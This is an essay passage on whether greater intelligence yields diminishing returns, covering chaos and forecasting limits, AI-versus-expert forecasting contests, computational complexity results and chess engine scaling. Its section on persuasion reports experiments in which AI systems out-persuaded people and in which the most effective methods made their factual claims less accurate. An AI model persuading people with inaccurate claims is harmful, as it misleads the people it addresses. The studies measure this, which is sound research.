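### Heninger's argument about superintelligence

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that chaos limits what any superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) begins with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intelligence, knowing all the forces in nature and the position of everything, could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could have little advantage over humans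 at a task, either because the task is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well.

They argue that many predictions are too hard for anyone. Every measurement has some error, and quantum mechanics guarantees uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things people care about, and no amount of thinking recovers the lost information. They conclude that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", because an agent cannot base plans on behaviour it cannot predict. Heninger suspects that this also applies to some human behaviour, which would make people harder to manipulate.

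The argument is sound for detailed, long-range prediction. Because there is a smallest possible starting error, it implies a ceiling on how far ahead anyone can predict, which is a stricter limit than logarithmic returns. The argument is weaker when it infers that intelligence is less useful because prediction is poor. As Laskar's result shows, we learn little from a proof that a system is chaotic until we know how far ahead the system can be predicted.

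Chaos can also limit everyone's predictions without making rivals equal. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would constrain a superintelligence but argues that this would not stop it from outsmarting humanity. The advantage from better prediction depends on the kind of chaos. If errors double daily at every scale, a rival with 1,000 times the precision can predict ten days further ahead, which could decide a contest. With Brisch and Kantz's weather figures, however, reducing the starting error from 1/100 to 1/10,000 extends the forecast by less than a day.

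### What an agent can do without detailed predictions

Averages often stay predictable after the details have become unpredictable. A forecaster can predict that July will be warmer than January in London, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day six months from now. In 2015 the European weather centre ECMWF reported that it could predict, months ahead, the monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather, and at five to six weeks it beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on several measures. Bandak and colleagues found that the probabilities of different flows in their turbulence model were predictable even though individual flows were not.

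Heninger and Johnson accept this and agree that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They reply that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started. Knowing the averages is also not enough when the details matter. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the solar system's next five billion years from almost identical starting positions. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. The simulations give the odds of such a collision but can't show whether it will happen.

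An agent may also be able to steer a chaotic system that it can't predict. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do this with very small corrections. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to paths that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. Their method is to wait until the system comes near one of these paths and then nudge it back each time it starts to drift away.

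Controlling a chaotic system takes far less precision than predicting it. Suppose the distance from the desired path doubles every second and a controller can measure it to within a millimetre. A forecast made at the start would be off by about a kilometre after 20 seconds. But if the controller measures and corrects the distance every second, the system never strays more than two millimetres, however long this continues. Sensitivity to small changes also means small pushes can have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA used the small amount of fuel left in an old spacecraft to send it past the Moon several times and on to a comet.

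Steering works only if the controller can keep measuring the system and correcting it faster than errors grow. That is feasible for a laser or a spacecraft, but errors in the atmosphere can grow in an enormous number of ways at once, and nobody has the means to correct them all. Steering also doesn't help someone who wants to predict what a system will do without interfering in it.

The most general reply is that an agent can choose plans that work whatever happens. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that people would ask a well-designed AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. Weather forecasts already support some planning of this kind. Palmer describes how forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread to estimate probabilities. Relief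 agencies decide in advance how likely a disaster must be before they send supplies, so they can act without knowing whether it will occur.

Such plans may still be worse than those an agent could make with perfect foresight. Suppose a storm hits a harbour on one day in 30. Closing the harbour for a day costs 1, and a storm that arrives while it is open does 20 in damage. With perfect forecasts, the harbour would close only on the day of the storm and lose 1 a month. Without forecasts, it would stay open and lose 20 a month, because closing every day would lose 30. A breakwater that prevents the damage for 5 a month would save 15 of the 19 that perfect forecasts would have saved. The remaining 4 is the loss from unpredictability. A cleverer engineer might design a breakwater that costs 3 a month, which would halve that loss without improving the forecast.

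## Predicting and persuading people

People are hard to predict for reasons besides chaos. Forecasters rarely know what everyone involved is thinking, and many outcomes depend on events that have no warning signs. Even the best possible predictor would make some errors with the information available, and statisticians call this irreducible error. If most of human experts' error is irreducible, a far more intelligent forecaster would do only slightly better.

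Forecasting contests often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that, given all the available information, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if they lose, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The expected score for any other forecast *p* is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², so nobody can expect to do better than 0.21.

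If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, and saying 70% would lower it by only 0.01. Moving to 65% halves the forecaster's error and achieves three quarters of that improvement. Halving the error again, by moving to 67.5%, improves the score by only a quarter as much as the first halving did.

A gain of 0.01 can still be worth having. If a contract that pays a dollar when the candidate wins sells for 60 cents on a betting market, someone who knows that the true chance is 70% can expect a profit of 10 cents, or 17% of the stake. But this advantage disappears once other traders know the same thing. It is also hard to tell from a contest who has such an edge, because luck affects the scores so much. On questions like this one, the better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 questions.

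The limit is hard to locate because nobody can observe an event's true chance directly. A forecaster is well calibrated if 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen, but someone else might be able to tell which ones will. The evidence for a limit is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from cases where much more powerful methods fail to improve on simple ones.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

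The best-known case is a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The data came from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children from birth with repeated interviews and tests. The organizers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, hardship at home and eviction. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organizers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

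The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error about 11% smaller than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, which described the mother's background and how the child or family was doing when the child was 9.

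The organizers then interviewed 40 of the families at length to find the cause of the error. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024) divides the error into two parts. Some was irreducible with these data because the surveys missed something important, measured it badly or ended before it happened. For example, a survey at age 9 could not record an accident at age 12. The rest was learning error, which arises when a method misses a pattern that the data could in principle support. With three times as many variables as families, the teams could easily have missed real patterns that were faint or complicated. The contest therefore shows that better methods gained little from these data, but it does not show that children's lives are inherently unpredictable.

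### Expert forecasters against AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* that irreducible error is high in many real-world tasks and that people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans forecast in teams. Scott Alexander disagrees with them in general, but in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) he calls forecasting a great test of their view.

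The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly matched a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
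| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by summer. Chance could easily explain the professionals' remaining lead. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best.

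ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

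This evidence is weaker than the Metaculus results because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty to compare them with current AI. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection. Some questions also come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on these questions than they would have done by copying the price. None reliably beat the price, though the superforecasters and one AI system came close.

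In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete directly on about 50 forecasting questions. People took the top two places in spring 2026. An AI system won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Metaculus forecasters had given that a 15% chance.

These results show that AI has caught up with expert forecasters, but not yet that it is meaningfully better, so they do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The AI team's scores rose steeply and then changed little once they reached the human level, as we would expect if AI and humans faced the same limit. But two seasons at that level are too few to tell whether the scores have stopped rising for good, and 99 questions may be too few to detect a small lead. All three comparisons moved in AI's favour during 2026, and AI systems are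 still improving, which suggests that AI will become at least slightly better than the experts.

#### How much room is left

The forecaster Daniel Reeves expects AI's lead to stay small. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he describes a study he and his colleagues published in 2010 on American football, baseball and film revenues. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, did barely better than very simple statistical models. Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather.

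Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a misleading example because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. In the 2010 study, the markets' Brier scores were only 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. Metaculus's professionals beat that baseline by 0.13, so geopolitics must be more predictable than sport. The professionals' average score was therefore about 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so no forecaster could improve on theirs by more than 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that remaining error is irreducible.

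Alexander makes rough guesses about how well AI could forecast by assuming that it will improve on the best people by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. If a good market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond human forecasters. These guesses depend heavily on which earlier advance he uses for comparison. One of them is chess, where machines can practise against themselves millions of times, which forecasters can't do with elections.

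Reeves also doubts that forecasting is a good test of what intelligence can achieve elsewhere. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game in which players make no decisions, so even a superintelligence would win no more often than a child. He expects AI to become vastly better than people at most other things. If he is right, a plateau in forecasting would not support the broader part of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

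Even if AI forecasting plateaued at the human level, it would still be cheaper and faster than human forecasting. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters can take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. One AI system answered his question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. Another company's founder told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but that it could not do so again because it had already taken the easy profits.

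### What makes an argument persuasive

Nobody can calculate how far the best possible argument would move someone, so persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier score's 0.21. Researchers can still measure whether more capable persuaders do better. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues. They showed these to 25,982 people and measured how much the readers' opinions changed. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, so there is little room for improvement once a model does both reliably.

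In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on people's opinions, a logarithmic return with no sign of a ceiling in the range they tested. Extra training for persuasion and better instructions mattered more, making models up to 51% and 27% more persuasive, respectively. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most effective methods got the models to use more factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate.

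Neither experiment compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did so in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The first experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by one point, which could be due to chance.

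When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its usual lead therefore seems to come more from speed than from better arguments, which fits the view that trained people are near the limit of what anyone can do in 50 words.

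The researchers attribute the lead to the number of factual claims that AI can fit into a conversation. The AI made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across their experiments the average number of claims had a close logarithmic relationship with persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation, by the researchers' count, and were still as persuasive as the slowed AI.

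AI was also better at getting people to act. In the last experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity Save the Children for years, and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. But when the researchers contacted people from the earlier experiments again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

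These results count against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general, at least in writing. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence of unexpected money to a children's charity hardly harms the giver's interests, and someone who would give 20 pence after a good conversation might be no easier to talk out of their savings.

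### Better reasoning and better data

In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, proposed a general reason for such limits. He described intelligence as a "conversion ratio", a measure of how efficiently a mind turns information into useful knowledge or skill. This ratio has a maximum, so raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and polishing a nearly round ball changes little. Chollet thinks clever people are close to the limit. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but argues that people can get many of these from tools.

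Even a mind at the limit of the ratio could achieve more with more data. Someone who already extracts 90% of the useful information in a set of data would gain only 11% more by reasoning perfectly. Twice as much data could add far more, provided it did not just repeat the first set. Chollet does not measure how close people are to the limit, and they may be much closer in some tasks than in others.

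The economics writer Noah Smith has suggested that people might be near the limit in some kinds of thinking, but he also argues that machines may find patterns people cannot. He calls these patterns "cloud laws", regularities that are real and usable but too diffuse for anyone to grasp or explain. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer hold a conversation, and then language models learned to do it from examples. Smith argues that a group of people could not find such patterns by working together either, because each member has to compress what they know into something they can tell the others.

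Language models show that machines can learn patterns nobody can write down. They are weaker evidence that machines can go beyond people, because people already used those patterns fluently. Weather may provide better evidence, since Dong and Mengaldo's model learned patterns that let it beat some physics-based forecasts. The Fragile Families Challenge is probably weak evidence against cloud laws in human lives, because it covered only 4,242 families, which is very little data for learning a diffuse pattern and vastly less than language models learned from.

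New data can also lower the irreducible error. Suppose again that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything forecasters know. A detailed new poll is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 45%, which averages out at 70%. The best expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 after good news and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 after bad news, or about 0.148 on average. The poll lowers the limit from 0.21 to 0.148. Without the poll, perfect reasoning would have improved the score of the forecaster who said 60% by only 0.01, about a sixth as much.

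Intelligence still helps here, because someone has to choose which poll to commission and interpret the results. A forecaster who reasons perfectly from published data may lose to one who reasons slightly less well but asks voters a better question. Getting the answer may still take time and money, though, and some of the information needed to predict an election does not exist until voters decide.

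## Problems that stay hard however clever the solver

Some problems are hard even for someone who has all the relevant information. A chess player can see the whole board, and a delivery company knows where its customers live, but finding the best move or the shortest route is still hard because there are too many possibilities to check. If every mind faces this difficulty, a far more intelligent mind might solve only slightly larger problems.

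### How the number of steps grows

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good alone but terrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are 2^*n* − 1 possible salads. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second. Someone who could imagine a billion salads per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is the time at one salad per second.)

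The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve in a given number of steps, depending on how the number of steps needed grows with the size of the problem.

| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest size with a billion steps | Largest size with a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^*n* | 29 | 39 |

If a problem of size *n* takes *n*³ steps, a machine 1,000 times faster can solve problems ten times as large in the same time, because 10³ is 1,000. If it takes 2^*n* steps, the faster machine can increase *n* by only about ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. In the second case, the largest solvable size grows with the logarithm of the machine's speed, much as the range of a forecast for a chaotic system grows with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurements.

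Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable otherwise. The definition is based on the worst case, so an intractable problem may have many easy instances.

### What mathematicians have proved

Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose such an algorithm existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and looping if it is "stops". The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so it could not work for every program.

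Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a similar trick in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem. A program can run any other program for a limited number of steps and then give the opposite answer, so no program that finishes within that limit can match it on every input. Computers can therefore solve more problems when they have enough extra time, and some problems solvable in about 2^*n* steps have no polynomial-time algorithm.

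Chess is a less artificial example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for a version of chess on an *n* × *n* board, the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with *n*. This result doesn't limit ordinary chess, which has a fixed board and a finite number of positions. A computer could in principle store the best move for every position, though there are far too many to store in practice.

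Many of the problems people most want to solve fall outside these proofs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. But no known way of finding such a group is much faster than trying every possible one.

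P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of NP problems, including this one, are equivalent, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime.

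Knowing whether P equals NP might not make much practical difference. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP, but the algorithm could be too slow to use. Or P could differ from NP while existing programs still handle the cases people care about.

Mathematicians recently confirmed a related limit, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of it on November 23, 2026. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the width of the grid. But the proven minimum is far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method takes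 for a grid of width *n*.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger limit than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A condition is satisfied if at least one of its three options holds, and the problem is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies every condition.

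Trying every choice for the *n* variables of a 3-SAT problem takes 2^*n* attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a better method from 1985, which takes time proportional to about 1.618^*n*. Ignoring the work at each step, this method can handle 57 variables in a trillion steps, instead of 39. It raises the solvable size by 44% at any machine speed, so a cleverer method can help more than a faster machine. But the time still grows exponentially, and the hypothesis was that it always would. It proposed that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

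The evidence for exponential hardness was mostly that people had failed to find much faster algorithms. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, called it a reasonable conjecture because, after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms barely improved on brute force. Researchers used the conjecture to argue that many other problems were hard too.

AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found an algorithm on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is a harder problem. People soon found simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof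 a month later. They used ChatGPT extensively, but the main ideas behind the construction were their own.

OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(*Cn* log log *n*/√(log *n*)) steps, where *n* is the number of variables and *C* is a constant, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Because √(log *n*) grows faster than log log *n*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*, however small, but it does so extremely slowly. If *C* were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still equal *n* at 65,536 variables, so the algorithm would save nothing. The exponent would fall to half of *n* only at 2^256 variables, a 78-digit number.

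The real algorithm is even less practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. No computer could store such a puzzle. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing programs on practical puzzles of this kind.

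The result also does not extend to all of NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement. The best known method still takes roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities.

### Limits of nature and limits of knowledge

Two other supposed limits fell that month. They concerned 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) and APSP (finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network). The standard methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and many researchers believed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) presents algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gains are tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would halve the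 number of steps only for a list of about 10^376 numbers.

Gasarch credits both algorithms to Anthropic in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Two years earlier he had written that he believed in these two limits and the Exponential Time Hypothesis because many people had tried and failed to break them, and that beyond this he had only his own opinion. OpenAI's AI has since proved a fourth conjecture he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, along with hundreds of other results, though it solved under 10% of the problems it was given, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). He thinks none of these results brings an answer to P versus NP any closer.

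Progress on a problem can nearly stop for decades and then resume, as it did for matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* grids. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) lists the improvements since then. The exponent fell to 2.807 in 1969 and 2.376 in 1990, but only to 2.371 by August 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25, a drop more than 20 times as large as all the progress of the previous 36 years. Anyone who had extrapolated from those years would have expected almost no further improvement. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers and writing them down takes at least *n*² steps.

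These cases show that some supposed limits on problem-solving were gaps in what people knew. Decades of failure by human experts were weak evidence about what a more capable solver could find. But the cases do not weaken proven limits such as Turing's, and they are poor evidence that greater intelligence makes hard problems easy in practice. For example, mathematicians have learned from the new 3-SAT algorithm, but so far nobody can use it to solve a useful puzzle any faster.

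### From hard problems to weak returns

Several writers have argued that superhuman AI would have little advantage because some problems are computationally hard. Ramez Naam points out that computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. He thinks designing better minds may be hard in the same way. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on the hardest mathematical problems will never run out of work.

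The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the reasoning step by step in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are intractable, so anyone can solve only small versions of them. The best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger versions than its rivals, and the slightly greater rewards this brings make little difference in the long run. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from these steps but disputes almost all of them.

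#### Easy cases, good approximations and different problems

The first step relies on worst cases, which may be rare. Branwen cites a satellite planning problem that became a 3-SAT-like puzzle with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. A program solved it in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single guess. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. But hard cases matter when an opponent can choose them, as in cryptography, where people design codes so that typical cases are hard to break. Branwen replies that spies can often avoid breaking the code by stealing the key or tampering with the computer.

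An approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. But even a good approximation can be intractable. One example is the problem of watching every road in a network with as few guards as possible, where at most three roads meet at each junction and a guard at a junction can watch all the roads that meet there. Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) that a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to come within less than 1/144 (about 0.7%) of the minimum would prove that P = NP.

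Good approximations also limit how much greater intelligence can help. If a route is already within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, even a perfect solver can shorten it by no more than that, so neither the difficulty of finding the exact answer nor further skill at finding it matters much for this task.

An agent can also change a problem or avoid it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself. Chemists use approximations because exact simulation is intractable, but a quantum computer might let them simulate some molecules directly. This is a strong reply, since finding a different problem to solve is itself a use of intelligence. Changing the problem does not help, though, when someone needs the answer to the original one.

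#### Small differences with large effects

Specialized hardware and careful programming can make a computation many times faster, and a powerful agent can also obtain more computers. But if a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, a million times more computing raises the largest solvable size by only about 20, whereas with *n*³ steps it multiplies that size by 100.

Branwen argues that even a slight advantage can be worth a lot. A runner can win by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a great deal from cutting its costs by one or two percent. Similarly, a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Branwen thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans have still transformed the planet, unlike cats.

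The comparison with cats shows that shrinking gains can still add up to an enormous difference, but not how much of that difference comes from individual intelligence, because people also build on what earlier generations learned. The runner's edge matters only against rivals, while the shipping company's savings are a real gain in efficiency.

Myhrvold's argument has held up worst. Branwen points out that Myhrvold cited chess and Go as things machines do well, though both games are computationally hard in their general form. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

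### What chess shows

Chess is a good test of these arguments because players have a precise measure of success. An Elo rating predicts how well one player will do against another. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal players can each expect 50%. A lead of 100 points raises this to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%.

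The exponential difficulty of generalized chess has not kept chess programs (engines) close to the human level. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, with Komodo, an engine rated 3358 in 2016. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94%, though this is a rough estimate because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) rates another engine, Stockfish 8, at about 3150 when it looks 21 half-moves ahead, which would give it an expected score of 82% against Carlsen's peak rating.

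#### Gains from more search

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports how an engine's results against a fixed opponent changed as the engine searched more before each move. Search is measured in visits, each of which explores one line of play. The last column shows the scores converted into Elo points using the formula above.

| Visits per move | Score against the same opponent | Implied lead in Elo points |
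|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.8% | −133 |
| 400 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 600 | 58.0% | 56 |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 117 |
| 1,600 | 74.8% | 189 |

The first doubling, from 200 visits to 400, added about 158 points. The next two, from 400 to 1,600, added about 82 each, close to the paper's estimate of 81 per doubling over that range. This suggests the gain per doubling shrinks, although the individual comparisons were noisy. At 600 visits, the engine chose the same move as it would with 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions, so it still had room to improve.

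If each doubling of search kept adding 81 points, the returns would be logarithmic, but ten doublings would still add 810 points. That would raise the engine's expected score against an initially equal opponent from 50% to 99%, so logarithmic returns can be enough for almost complete dominance. However, ten doublings would require about 1,000 times as much search, and the gains might not stay at 81 points for that long.

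Chess skill also likely has a ceiling, near which further improvement brings almost nothing against an opponent who is also nearly perfect. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The strongest engines already draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, and they draw more often when both have more time per move. Tournament organizers often make them start from unbalanced positions so that more games have a winner. If one engine wins 10% of its games against a rival and draws the rest, it scores 55% and leads by 35 Elo points. If better play by both reduces its wins to 2%, its lead falls to 7 points.

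#### Playing without a queen

Chess engines are now so much stronger than people that some play with a handicap. Versions of the engine Leela that anyone can play online start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that more search helped these engines only up to a point. Without its queen, Leela won 35.25% of its games against a fixed opponent when it searched 800 positions per move, but only 25.40% when it searched more. It did best with about 10,000 positions per move when playing without a rook, and about 20,000 without a knight.

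This is a measured case of negative returns, likely caused by a wrong assumption about the opponent. With more search, Leela played more like the strongest engines in normal chess, which choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. A player missing a queen can't win against good replies, so it does better by setting traps that a weaker opponent may fall into.

A better method, called search-contempt, largely solved the problem. Chess programmers use the word "contempt" for treating an opponent as weaker than oneself. The method raised Leela's win rate without a queen to 57.81% with about the same amount of computing. It also added 150 Elo points against people online, enough to turn an even score against a given player into about 70%. The negative returns therefore came from using more computing power with an unsuitable method, and better reasoning about the opponent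 restored the gains. The handicap still matters, because even a perfect player without a queen would almost certainly lose to another perfect player, and can win only if its opponent makes enough mistakes.

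## When materials, experiments and time hold intelligence back

Working out what to do is often only part of a task. An engineer with the best design for a bridge still needs steel, workers and time to build it. Economists call two inputs complementary when a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If intelligence depends on complementary inputs that are harder to increase, its returns will diminish even when the thinking keeps improving.

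### Amodei's limiting factors

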